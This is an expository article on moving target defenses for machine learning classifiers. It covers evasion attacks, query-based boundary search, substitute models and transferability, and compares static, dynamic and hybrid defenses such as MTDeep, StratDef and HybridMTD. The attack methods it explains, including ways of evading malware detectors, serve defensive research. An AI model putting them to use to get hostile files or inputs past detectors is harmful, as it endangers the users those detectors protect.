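# Dynamic and Hybrid Moving Target Defenses Against Evasion of Machine Learning Classifiers

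## Evasion attacks and why a fixed classifier is easy to study

A moving target defense protects a machine learning classifier by changing the model that produces its answers. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders change network addresses or memory layouts so an attacker's information goes out of date. For classifiers, the threat is the evasion attack, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier gives the answer they want.

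### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. It might match a photograph to the name of an animal, or sort files into malicious and benign. Developers train a classifier by adjusting the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs match the known classes of many examples. The model takes as input a list of numbers, called features, that represent the object. A photograph's features are the brightness values of its pixels, while a file's may be counts of certain keywords, or ones and zeros that mark which functions the file uses.

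Many two-class classifiers compute a score and use it to choose a class. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) writes this score as g(x), where x is the input's features. The classifier answers "legitimate" if g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of points where the answer changes, which here is where g(x) crosses zero.

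An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong even though the input's true class has not changed. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, write it as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input, δ is an alteration whose size is below a limit ε, and the classifier's answer for x′ differs from the true class. In an evasion attack, the alteration happens at test time, when the classifier is already in use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

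In the best-known image example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. People could not see the difference, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

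Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n features, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who moves every feature by ε, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by ε × m × n. With 100,000 features and an average weight of 0.01, moving each feature by only 0.007 raises the score by 7. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the positive and negative changes to the score cancel. The attacker therefore needs information about the model to choose the right direction for every feature.

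Malware adds a constraint because an altered malicious program must still work, whereas an altered photograph only has to look the same to a person. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such therefore require the attacker to get the altered file classified as benign and to pass a check that it still does what the original did.

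Biggio and colleagues worked under a similar restriction with PDF files, a common carrier of malware. Their features were counts of the keywords that describe a file's embedded objects. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 0.5 percent of the benign ones. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier, which scores files by a weighted sum. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary and an attack that follows its slope had little to guide it. Evasion of the neural networks rose when the researchers also steered the altered files towards typical benign ones.

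Classifiers remain vulnerable to evasion after a decade of research. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns a standard family of image networks, and NIST still lists designing models that resist evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem. NIST also notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defenses that researchers had tested against weak ones.

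### What the attacker knows

Early studies assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. Researchers now distinguish several levels of attacker knowledge.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and training data, and can calculate directly which changes push the score towards the boundary. Few real attackers have this much access, but researchers study the case mainly because a defense that survives it should also survive weaker attackers. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the model.

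Black-box attackers learn more from each query when the system returns a score or a confidence level than when it returns only the final answer. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, shows that if a linear classifier with D features returns its score, D + 1 queries are enough to reconstruct it, since there are D weights and one constant to find and each score supplies one equation. A final answer reveals only which side of the boundary the input is on. Withholding scores slows the attack but does not stop it. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

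An attacker without access to the model has two routes. The direct one is to query the target, adjust the input based on the answer, and try again. *Classifier Evasion* gives the example of a spammer who opens a dummy account with a webmail provider and sends test messages to it. Queries take resources, and a long series of them arouses suspicion. Malware also requires different adjustments from images, because a program either uses a function or does not, so the attacker cannot change that feature slightly. Rashid and Such describe query attacks that instead add features from benign programs to the malicious one.

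In the indirect route, the attacker trains a substitute model, an imitation of the target that the attacker can inspect freely. The attacker then makes an adversarial example for the substitute and submits it to the target. This works because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues observed this early on in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where an alteration made for one network also fooled a second network trained on a different subset of the data. NIST reports one explanation from the literature, that different models trained for the same task end up with intersecting decision boundaries.

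An attacker can train a substitute classifier with little data and few queries. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the real classifier, and used the real classifier's answers as labels. Without the extra steering towards benign files, the resulting attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used about 2,000 queries to train substitute networks with eight hidden layers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries against each of two commercial services, and made Amazon's misclassify 96.19 percent of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94 percent.

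Those figures describe services from a decade ago, and transfer can be far from complete. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that was adversarially trained, meaning that adversarial examples with their correct labels were added to its training data. Examples made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6 percent of the time, while examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9 percent of the time. How far an adversarial example transfers depends on both models, which matters a good deal for any defense that replaces one model with another.

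### Why it helps the attacker if the classifier stays the same

Both routes rely on the classifier staying the same. The simplest example is a detector with a single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes every input below some boundary and flags the rest. The attacker knows that 0 passes and 1 does not, and wants to find the highest value that passes.

The efficient method is to query the midpoint, keep the half that must contain the boundary, and repeat. If the boundary is at 0.3, the search runs as follows.

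| Query | Value sent | Answer | Where the boundary must lie | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | flagged | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | passed | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | flagged | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | flagged | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 0.2998 | passed | 0.2998 to 0.3008 | 1/1024 |

Ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1024 of the starting range, and twenty locate it to within a millionth. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives the general rule that binary search takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up, to shrink a range of width G to a width of at most η, and that no other method has a better worst case.

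The same search also helps against real classifiers, which have many features. Any straight line from a flagged input to an accepted one crosses the boundary, and repeatedly halving the line will find a crossing. The harder part is choosing lines that lead to a small alteration. The 2010 paper solves this for classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. When the size of an alteration is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to the features, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker needs to find only one good crossing point rather than map the whole boundary.

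All of this assumes that the classifier is deterministic and does not change during the search. Halving is fast because each answer permanently rules out half of the remaining range. In the example above, a single misleading "passed" on the first query would send the search into the upper half, and the nine remaining answers would narrow down a range that does not contain the boundary.

A fixed classifier also helps the attacker after the search is over. It gives the same input the same answer, so an adversarial example that succeeds once succeeds every time. This is Amich and colleagues' main argument against fixed models, including those hardened by adversarial training. A thousand queries is a lot of effort for a piece of malware that gets through once, but very little if the same file gets through ten thousand times. If a vendor has installed identical copies of a detector on many machines,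 one successful example may work against all of them.

### From changing addresses to changing models

Computer security faced the same problem before machine learning did. *Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer, 2016) attributes much of the attacker's advantage to systems staying the same. Identical copies of a popular program may run on millions of machines, and attackers can study a local copy for as long as they like. Moving target techniques reduce that advantage. One regularly changes the internet addresses of the machines in a network, which hinders a worm that carries a fixed list of addresses to infect. Another, address space layout randomization, is included in most modern operating systems and varies the memory addresses a program uses, so that an attacker does not know where to place malicious code.

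Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, add port numbers, virtual machines and operating systems to the things that defenders have moved. They trace the idea to the 1970s, when engineers ran several independently written versions of a program to guard against faults. It gained prominence in 2009 through a summit organized by NITRD, the US government's program for networking and computing research. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs’ Report* (2009) sums up the goal as "Attacks only work once if at all". The *moving target defense* entry in NIST's glossary lists more modest goals: greater uncertainty for attackers, a shorter window of opportunity and more effort needed to probe.

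A moving target defense for a classifier changes the decision function, and with it the decision boundary, while the classifier's address can stay the same. The defender keeps several models or makes new ones, and changes which model answers. A dynamic defense may do this on any query, while a hybrid defense keeps its answers fixed until a trigger makes it change its models.

Movement alone is not enough. The summit's co-chairs pointed out that identical spare parts are useless because they all share the same flaws, and asked for diversity among the parts. Classifiers have the same problem when adversarial examples transfer. If an example made for the old model also fools the new one, switching models does not stop it. Okhravi and colleagues also describe how an attacker who can break only one of several alternating platforms may wait until that platform is running. When the attacker needs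 only one brief success, moving between platforms can make matters worse. A set of models with one weak member carries a similar risk.

If the models differ enough, the defender hopes that probing will become unreliable, because responses collected at different times may reflect different decision boundaries. The defender also hopes that successful adversarial examples will stop working, because today's model may correctly classify an example that evaded yesterday's.

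## What separates static, dynamic and hybrid defenses

Rashid and Such distinguish static, dynamic and hybrid defenses by whether and when the answer to the same input can change. A static defense, such as an ordinary fixed classifier, always returns the same answer. A dynamic defense may return the answer y at first and a different answer y′ later. A hybrid defense keeps returning y until some condition holds, for example that its models have answered a set number of queries. It then changes, and may return y′ for the same input.

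Read literally, the first definition also fits a hybrid defense, which may also return y at first and y′ later. The two kinds of defense differ in what happens between changes, and we can define this difference precisely with basic probability.

### A formal statement

Let P_t(y|x) be the chance that a defense answers y to input x at time t. This is the share of y answers we would get if we froze the defense at time t, including its counters and clocks, and submitted x to the frozen copy many times.

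- Under a static defense, P_t(y|x) is 0 or 1 for every input and answer, and it never changes with time.
- Under a dynamic defense, P_t(y|x) is strictly between 0 and 1 for some inputs.
- Under a hybrid defense, P_t(y|x) is always 0 or 1, but for some inputs it switches from one to the other at a trigger. The period between two changes is an interval.

Theoretical work typically treats every classifier as randomized. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomized classifier as one that maps each input to a probability distribution over answers and draws its answer from that distribution. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which one answer has probability 1.

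Even a working dynamic defense usually gives the same answer when an input is repeated, because its answers vary only for some inputs. If every model in the pool, the set of models that produce the answers, classifies an input the same way, it makes no difference which one the defense draws. When Rashid and Such submitted the same inputs repeatedly to StratDef, a dynamic defense for malware detection, its predictions varied by an average of 5.7 percent on Android apps and 2.7 percent on Windows programs.

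### Randomness and change are separate properties

The definitions involve two properties. One is randomness within an interval, meaning the same pool can classify the same input differently if it is submitted twice. The other is change between intervals, meaning a new pool may classify an input differently from the old one. A defense can have either property, both or neither.

Suppose a malware detector has three models, A, B and C, and an attacker has an altered file that gets past A but not B or C.

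| Answers within an interval | Change between intervals | Kind of defense | Example | Chance that the file passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | No | Static | A answers every query | 1 |
| May vary | No | Dynamic | A, B or C answers, at random each time | 1/3 |
| Always the same | Yes | Hybrid | A answers 1,000 queries, then B takes over | 1, then 0 |
| May vary | Yes | Dynamic, with a trigger | A, B or C answers at random; after 1,000 queries, D, E and F replace them | 1/3, then the share of D, E and F that the file gets past |

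A hybrid defense can fail as often as the random draw on average, but at different times. If it uses A, B and C for 1,000 queries each, it passes the file a third of the time over all 3,000 queries, as the random draw does, but only during A's turn. An attacker who finds the file early in that turn can reuse it with certainty until the turn ends, and then it stops working. Under the random draw, every submission of the file has a one-in-three chance of passing, no matter when the attacker sends it.

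Rashid and Such do not name a defense with both properties, but they effectively recommend one when they suggest cycling through models from query to query, so that an attacker cannot reliably tell how often the predictions change. Under a plain hybrid defense, a single input whose answer changes can reveal when the replacement happened. If answers already vary between queries, the attacker has to detect a change in how often each answer appears. With a large pool, a file's chance of passing might move from 33 to 40 percent at the trigger, and the attacker would need several hundred submissions on each side of the change to distinguish it from chance variation.

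A defense that rotates through A, B and C in a fixed order, changing after every query, is formally hybrid because nothing about it is random. But to an attacker whose queries are mixed in with other people's, each choice looks random.

### Hard cases

An ensemble is a group of models that answer together. If they take a majority vote, the defense is static despite having many models, because each model always votes the same way on the same input. Rashid and Such class voting as static, including veto voting, in which a single vote for "malware" determines the answer. However, if the number of models is even and the system breaks ties at random, each answer has a one-half chance on a tied input, so the ensemble is dynamic on those inputs and static on the rest.

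A defense can be static even if its choice of model looks random from outside. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, keep N models and answer input x with model number 1 + (H(x) mod N), where H is a secret hash function. The same input always reaches the same model, so P_t(y|x) is 0 or 1.

Kariyappa and colleagues designed the system to defend against model theft rather than evasion. In model theft, an attacker trains a copy of a classifier on its outputs. They trained the ensemble's models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so a copy has to fit a mix of several decision boundaries. In one test on handwritten digits, a copy of an ordinary classifier reached 90.18 percent accuracy, while a copy of the ensemble reached 51.34 percent. The hash had to stay the same under small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation.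 Otherwise, an attacker could send slightly altered versions of one image to reach every model and average their outputs.

Some privacy defenses also use repeatable randomness. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes how LinkedIn adds random noise to the statistics it reports to advertisers. If the noise were new each time, an advertiser could repeat a query and average the noise away, so the system computes it from the query and a fixed secret. *MemGuard* (2019) hides whether a record was in a classifier's training data by sometimes adding noise to the confidence scores. If the choice to add noise were random for every query, an attacker who knew the method could repeat a query, see both versions of the scores, and work out from their frequencies which was genuine. MemGuard therefore bases the choice on a hash of the input.

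This repeatability stops the attacker from learning the average answer, but it also lets the attacker reuse an example that evaded the classifier. A defender could limit the reuse by changing the secret from time to time, which would reassign inputs to models and turn the static defense into a hybrid one.

A language model can also act as a classifier, for example when a company uses it to label messages as spam. The model computes a probability for each possible next word. At a temperature of zero it picks the most probable word, but at a higher temperature it draws the word at random, so the same message can get different labels. Such a classifier is dynamic under the formal statement, but it is not a moving target defense, because it is a single model and Rashid and Such reserve that term for systems that use several.

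A random mixture whose proportions never change is still a moving target defense by their definition. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines a mixture as a probability distribution over a finite set of classifiers. If a system draws from the same distribution on every query, individual answers vary, but the probability of each label for a given input, P_t(y|x), stays constant. The mixture is dynamic because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for some inputs, even though they don't change over time. Randomization also changes what counts as an adversarial example. An altered input has a success rate because, as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out, it may fool the classifier on one draw and not on the next. A fixed list of adversarial examples therefore no longer makes sense.

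Other defenses are designed to change models but can end up static. MTDeep, a dynamic defense, computes how often to use each of its models, and the result can be to use one model all the time. P_t(y|x) then stays fixed at 0 or 1, so the system is static. Rashid and Such concluded that this happened in their malware tests. A hybrid defense is also static if its trigger never fires. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, so a detector that is busy around the clock would keep its old ones. Even when the trigger fires, it has no effect on a particular input if the new models classify that input the same way as the old ones.

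The label therefore has to describe how a defense behaves over a stated period, regardless of what its designers intended. If a defense replaces its models after 1,000 queries and an attacker needs only 200, that attacker may face a static classifier throughout the attack. Rashid and Such advise developers to test whether their defenses move in practice.

### Goodfellow's argument against fixed models

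In *A Research Agenda*, an earlier paper, Goodfellow (2019) uses "dynamic" in a sense that treats the mixture with constant proportions differently. He objects to the usual way of measuring security against adversarial examples, in which researchers make the worst allowed change to each naturally occurring input and report the average error rate. That average does not account for an attacker who finds one mistake and keeps repeating it.

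Goodfellow's simplest illustration needs no altered inputs at all. The attacker submits ordinary examples until the classifier gets one wrong, then repeats that one. If the classifier's normal error rate is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r submissions on average, and every later submission is an error. Over m submissions, the error rate is about

(m − 1/r) / m.

If a classifier is wrong 2 percent of the time, an attacker needs about 50 submissions to find an input it misclassifies. If the attacker then resubmits that input until reaching 10,000 submissions, the classifier gets about 99.5 percent of them wrong. To limit that to 5 percent, its normal error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Adversarial training does not help, because it generally does not reduce errors on ordinary inputs and often increases them.

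Randomness makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Because a mistake may not recur, the attacker has to record how often each input succeeds and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if the model's most probable answer to some input is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half. An attacker who keeps submitting that input will cause errors at least half the time for as long as the model stays in use. In the three-model example, a file that gets past two of the models succeeds two times in three. This is why Goodfellow calls any fixed model a "sitting duck", even one with built-in randomness.

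The figure of one half applies when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. An attacker who wants one particular class out of k can only count on a success rate of 1/k. Malware detectors usually have two classes, so for them the figure is still one half.

*Randomization matters* seems to conflict with this, concluding that a suitable mixture can beat any deterministic classifier on adversarial risk, the expected error rate when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Both results can hold because they concern different attackers. Adversarial risk averages over naturally occurring inputs, while Goodfellow's attacker chooses the single worst input and keeps using it. A mixture can lower the average and still leave that attacker a reliable weak point.

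How much the weak point matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow compares a face recognition system at a guarded entrance, where a person who fails may be arrested, with a detector of fake images that anyone can test from anonymous accounts. An input that passes one time in three is risky to try at the entrance, but where failure has no penalty, an attacker can try ten times and have a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

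Goodfellow proposes dynamic models, which change their decision function continually during deployment. His toy example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to classify one it has seen before. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting a misclassified input, and the attacker's success rate falls to the normal error rate or below. The scheme would be impractical for many services, since two people who receive the same legitimate email may both ask whether it is spam. Attackers could also evade the memory check by changing the input slightly each time. An attacker with a private copy of the model could collect thousands of different misclassified inputs in advance and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100 percent.

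Goodfellow offered the example only to show that some dynamic defense can beat every fixed one against some attack, and the article reports no experiments. He expected that defenders would have to combine changing the model with other measures, such as refusing to answer in doubtful cases and limiting queries so that attackers do not find weak points faster than updates remove them.

Goodfellow calls a defense dynamic if its probabilities change over time, whereas Rashid and Such call it dynamic if its answer can vary from one query to the next. A mixture with constant proportions is therefore dynamic for Rashid and Such but fixed for Goodfellow. The classifier that remembers its inputs is not random. Its answer to an input stays fixed until a trigger changes it, and the trigger is that the input has appeared before. By the formal statement, it therefore behaves like a hybrid defense, although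 no new model takes over.

The difference matters when information about the model leaks. Goodfellow hoped for defenses that change the model unpredictably, so that an attacker who once had a full description of it would quickly lose that advantage. A constant mixture cannot provide this, because once an attacker knows the models and their proportions, that knowledge stays accurate.

### Other meanings of "hybrid"

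In network security, "hybrid" usually means something else. The survey by Cho and colleagues uses it in two senses, the first of which concerns timing. A time-based defense moves on a schedule, and an event-based one moves when something happens, such as an intrusion alert. A hybrid defense does both, so an alert can trigger an early move, and a maximum interval between moves guards against attacks that nobody detects. A classifier that replaces its models every hour is time-based in this sense, but it is hybrid by Rashid and Such's definition if its answers stay fixed during the hour.

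*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) also sorts defenses by timing, and describes some that switch after detecting an attack or losing a server or network link. Network researchers thus already had terms for triggers, but they did not call a defense "hybrid" merely because it had one.

Cho and colleagues' survey uses "hybrid" in a second sense, for a defense that combines at least two of three techniques. Shuffling rearranges a system's settings, such as its addresses. Diversity uses different implementations of the same function, and redundancy keeps spare copies. A hybrid defense might, for instance, move a virtual machine between hosts while keeping replicas of it. The survey uses "dynamic" broadly too, contrasting moving target defense as a whole with conventional static defense.

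Tahayori and colleagues call their classifier defense HybridMTD in this second sense, because it combines shuffling with diversity. Tahayori introduced it in a 2024 master's thesis, *Assessing Adversarial Attack Feasibility and HybridMTD Defense Strategies in Machine Learning*, and published it with Saad and colleagues in a 2025 conference paper, *HybridMTD*. The system has ten neural networks. For each input, it picks four at random, from 210 possible combinations, and returns the answer with the most votes, breaking ties at random. By Rashid and Such's definitions, HybridMTD is dynamic, because it selects models again for every input and has no trigger.

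Voting makes the system less random than drawing one model would. In a two-class problem, an altered file that fools three of the ten networks would pass 30 percent of the time if the system drew one network. With four networks voting, it passes about 18 percent of the time, because it must fool at least three of them, or fool two and have the tie broken in its favor. If the file fools seven of the ten, voting instead raises its chance of passing from 70 to about 82 percent. Voting pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, the values it would have under a static defense, so it helps the defender only when most of the networks resist the attack.

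The experiments fit this pattern. In one attack on handwritten digits, HybridMTD classified 94.93 percent of the altered images correctly, compared with 74.63 percent for one randomly drawn network and 0.26 percent for a single fixed network. Under the same attack on Twitter sentiment classification, HybridMTD classified only 47.71 percent of the altered posts correctly, because examples made for a few networks also fooled most of the others.

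Two features of the tests make the gains hard to attribute to movement. Even the attackers who knew all ten networks aimed their examples at only four, though they could have tried to fool all ten. Tahayori and colleagues also compared the system only with single networks, fixed or randomly drawn, and not with a plain vote of all ten. Such a vote would be static except for ties, and it might account for much of the improvement.

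## Dynamic defenses: choosing a model anew for each query

Defenders usually build a dynamic defense in three steps. They train several models for the same task and try to make them fail on different inputs. They then decide how often each model should answer. Finally, the deployed system draws one model at random for each query and returns that model's answer. Only one model runs per query, whereas a majority vote runs all of them.

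The attacker may know every model and the probability of drawing it, as long as the next draw stays secret. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) add in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the draw must not depend on the input, because otherwise an attacker could tamper with the choice of model.

### A small game

Suppose the pool contains models A and B, and the attacker has two attacks, a and b. The table gives each model's accuracy on inputs altered by each attack.

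| | Attack a | Attack b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 20% |

A defender who can use only one model should choose B, which is right at least 20 percent of the time. Now suppose the defender draws A with probability p and B otherwise. The accuracy is

- 10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p under attack a, and
- 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p under attack b.

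Using A more often raises accuracy against b and lowers it against a. The attacker will pick whichever attack leaves the lower accuracy, so the defender does best when the two accuracies are equal. That happens at p = 5/12, where both are 45 percent. An even split would guarantee only 40 percent, because the attacker would choose a.

If the attacker also has a third attack, c, that leaves both models at 20 percent accuracy, then accuracy under c is 20 percent for every p, and the mixture is no better than B alone. Attack a does more damage to A, and attack b does just as much to B, but c works equally well whichever model the defender draws. If c left both models at 40 percent, the defender could still guarantee 40 percent. A random draw protects only against attacks whose success depends on the model, so the gain depends on how well the attacker's best shared attack transfers.

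### How MTDeep computes its probabilities

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this reasoning to image classifiers. It models the defense as a game between a defender and two types of user. Legitimate users submit ordinary images, while attackers choose from a list of attacks, one designed for each network in the pool. The game is Bayesian because the users' types are hidden. The defender cannot tell who sent a given query and knows only the probability α that it came from an attacker. It is also a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender fixes the probability of selecting each network, and the attacker watches the deployed system long enough to infer these probabilities and then picks the best attack.

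Let x_n be the probability of drawing network n, r_n its accuracy on ordinary images and R_n,u its accuracy under attack u. The defender chooses the probabilities to maximize

α × Σ x_n R_n,u* + (1 − α) × Σ x_n r_n,

where u* is the attack that fools the mixture most often.

α can determine whether the defense moves at all. Suppose model A from the small game is right on 99 percent of ordinary inputs and model B on 93 percent. If fewer than one query in eleven is hostile, always using A gives the highest overall accuracy, which makes the system static. Above that level, the best choice jumps to the 5/12 mixture.

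Sengupta and colleagues tested three networks on handwritten digits. The table shows each network's accuracy under each attack and the probability that MTDeep chooses that network when every query is hostile. The MTDeep row is the average of the networks' accuracies, weighted by those probabilities.

| | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network | Probability |
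|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% | 0.274 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 0.061 |
| Hierarchical recurrent network | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 0.665 |
| MTDeep | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | |
| Equal probabilities | 27.9% | 24.5% | 40.8% | |

As in the small game, the best mixture makes the attacker indifferent between the attacks. The recurrent network answers two thirds of the queries, even though its own worst-case accuracy is below 10 percent, because the attack that defeats it does little harm to the convolutional network. The mixture's worst-case accuracy on altered images is 29 percent, compared with 12 percent for the best single network. Even so, Sengupta and colleagues do not recommend the mixture as a stand-alone defense.

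Another test of MTDeep used six well-known networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack was a universal perturbation, a single alteration that fools a network on most images. MTDeep gave two of the networks a probability of zero and reached 42 percent accuracy, compared with about 22 percent for the best single network.

To measure how much a pool can gain, Sengupta and colleagues define its differential immunity. For each attack, they take the highest and lowest error rates it causes among the networks, in percent, and compute

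(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1).

The pool's score is the smallest value over all attacks. A value near 1 means that every attack leaves at least one network largely unaffected, and a value near 0 means that some attack affects them all about equally. The digit networks scored only 0.29 despite their different architectures, because the attack on the convolutional network causes error rates of 88 percent on its target and about 64 percent on the other two. The ImageNet pool scored 0.34.

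Poorly chosen probabilities can make a pool worse than one of its members. In a further test, the three networks for classifying digits had adversarial training, and the attacker had an additional, stronger attack. The convolutional network alone had a worst-case error of 20 percent. Equal probabilities gave 23 percent, because a third of the queries went to the recurrent network, which the new attack fooled 40 percent of the time. The paper reports an error of about 24 percent for MTDeep, but that appears to be the figure for equal probabilities, since MTDeep can always send every query to its best network. Solving the game with the published accuracies gives the convolutional network about 60 percent of the queries and the perceptron 40, for an error of 16 percent. These differences are rough because the results for the new attack come from only 20 images.

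MTDeep's guarantee covers only the attacks in its table. Each is designed to fool one network rather than several at once, as attack c does in the small game. The attacker must also use the same attack on every image, although a real attacker could choose the most effective one for each. These restrictions may make the mixture look stronger than it is.

### How StratDef chooses and weights its models

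StratDef adapts the approach to malware detection and puts more effort into choosing the pool. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, start with candidates from several families, such as decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Some are ordinary models and others already have a defense of their own, such as adversarial training. The researchers test every candidate at several attack intensities and give it a score:

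accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate.

F1 combines the share of malware the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AUC measures how reliably the model ranks malicious files above benign ones. A defender who cares most about false alarms could weight the terms differently.

There are two ways to pick the pool from these scores. "Best" takes the five highest-scoring models at each intensity, even if they are all from the same family. "Variety" takes the highest-scoring model from each family, in the hope that an example made for a neural network, say, will transfer less well to a decision tree.

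StratDef then sets the probabilities in one of three ways. One is a Bayesian Stackelberg game like MTDeep's, but with different payoffs. In malware detection, some attacks produce few usable examples because the altered program must still work. Rashid and Such therefore multiply each attack's success rate by the number of examples it produces, and rescale the result to between 0 and 100. An attack that produces 1,000 files, half of which evade a model, counts for more than one that produces 100 files, 90 of which evade it.

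Another method uses only the models' ranking, counting up from rank 1 for the lowest-scoring model. Each model's probability is its rank divided by the sum of the ranks, so with five models, the best answers 5/15 of the queries and the worst 1/15. The third method gives every model the same probability, and Rashid and Such include it mainly as a baseline.

The ranking method is simple, but it doesn't account for which attacks fool which models. In the small game with two attacks, ranking B above A would give B two thirds of the queries and guarantee 40 percent accuracy, while the reverse ranking would guarantee only 30 percent. Solving the game guarantees 45 percent, but the solution may be a single model if one is more robust than the rest. The ranking method always mixes models once the defender expects any attacks, so a defender who wants the answers to vary, for example to confuse attackers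 who probe the system, may prefer it.

For each query, StratDef chooses a model by weighted random selection, which Rashid and Such describe as rolling a biased die. If the defender has no information about likely attackers, the system uses the probabilities computed for the strongest attacker and the highest attack intensity.

### When mixing two models helps

Payoff tables average over many inputs, so they don't show how the models' weaknesses overlap on each one. Adversarial risk accounts for this overlap, because the attacker picks the worst allowed change to each input separately. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) use this measure to work out exactly when mixing two models helps.

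With two models, every input falls into one of five groups. Suppose the defender uses model 1 with probability p. The shares in this table are an example.

| What the attacker can do to the input | Share of inputs | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but never both by the same change | 0.20 | the larger of p and 1 − p |
| Fool both models by the same change | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fool only model 1 | 0.05 | p |
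| Fool only model 2 | 0.09 | 1 − p |
| Fool neither | 0.41 | 0 |

Model 1 alone has an adversarial risk η1 of 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.50, and model 2 alone has a risk η2 of 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.54. Choosing each model with equal probability for each query gives a risk of 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.045 = 0.42, which is lower than that of either model alone.

The gain comes from the inputs in the top row, whose share is d. On these inputs, the attacker has to target one model, and an even split makes the attack fail half the time whichever model they choose. Shifting probability towards model 1 makes attacks on its weaknesses succeed more often, but reduces the damage on inputs where only model 2 is weak. In the example, each extra hundredth of probability on model 1 raises the risk by 0.01 × (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.09), or 0.0016.

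The general result is that mixing helps only if

d > |η1 − η2|.

The best mixture then uses each model for half the queries, with a risk of (η1 + η2 − d)/2. With η1 = 0.50, η2 = 0.54 and d = 0.20, the risk is again 0.42. If d were only 0.03, the even split would have a risk of 0.505, which is higher than model 1's 0.50, so the defender should use model 1 alone.

The theorem rules out a 90:10 split as the only best choice, even when one model is better than the other. This is consistent with the small game, where the best probability was 5/12, because the attacker there has to use one attack on all inputs, while here the attacker can tailor the change to each input.

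Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove limits for larger pools. A mixture of M models that each have a risk of η cannot have a risk below η/M. Five models with a risk of 0.50 could in principle reach 0.10, but only if the attacker could never fool two of them with the same change. Adding a second model with more than twice the risk of the first never helps. A mixture cannot do worse than its worst member, but an ensemble that averages its models' scores can. In practice, d is hard to make large because adversarial examples transfer.

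### The dispute over randomized ensembles

Researchers have disagreed about whether mixtures are more robust than single models. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues argue that they are. They take any deterministic classifier, find the best attack on it, and add a second classifier that responds as well as possible to that attack. An attack designed for one of the two should then tend to fail on the other. They prove that, with suitable probabilities, the mixture has a lower risk than the original classifier. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses changes deterministically and is penalized for each input changed or for the size of the changes.

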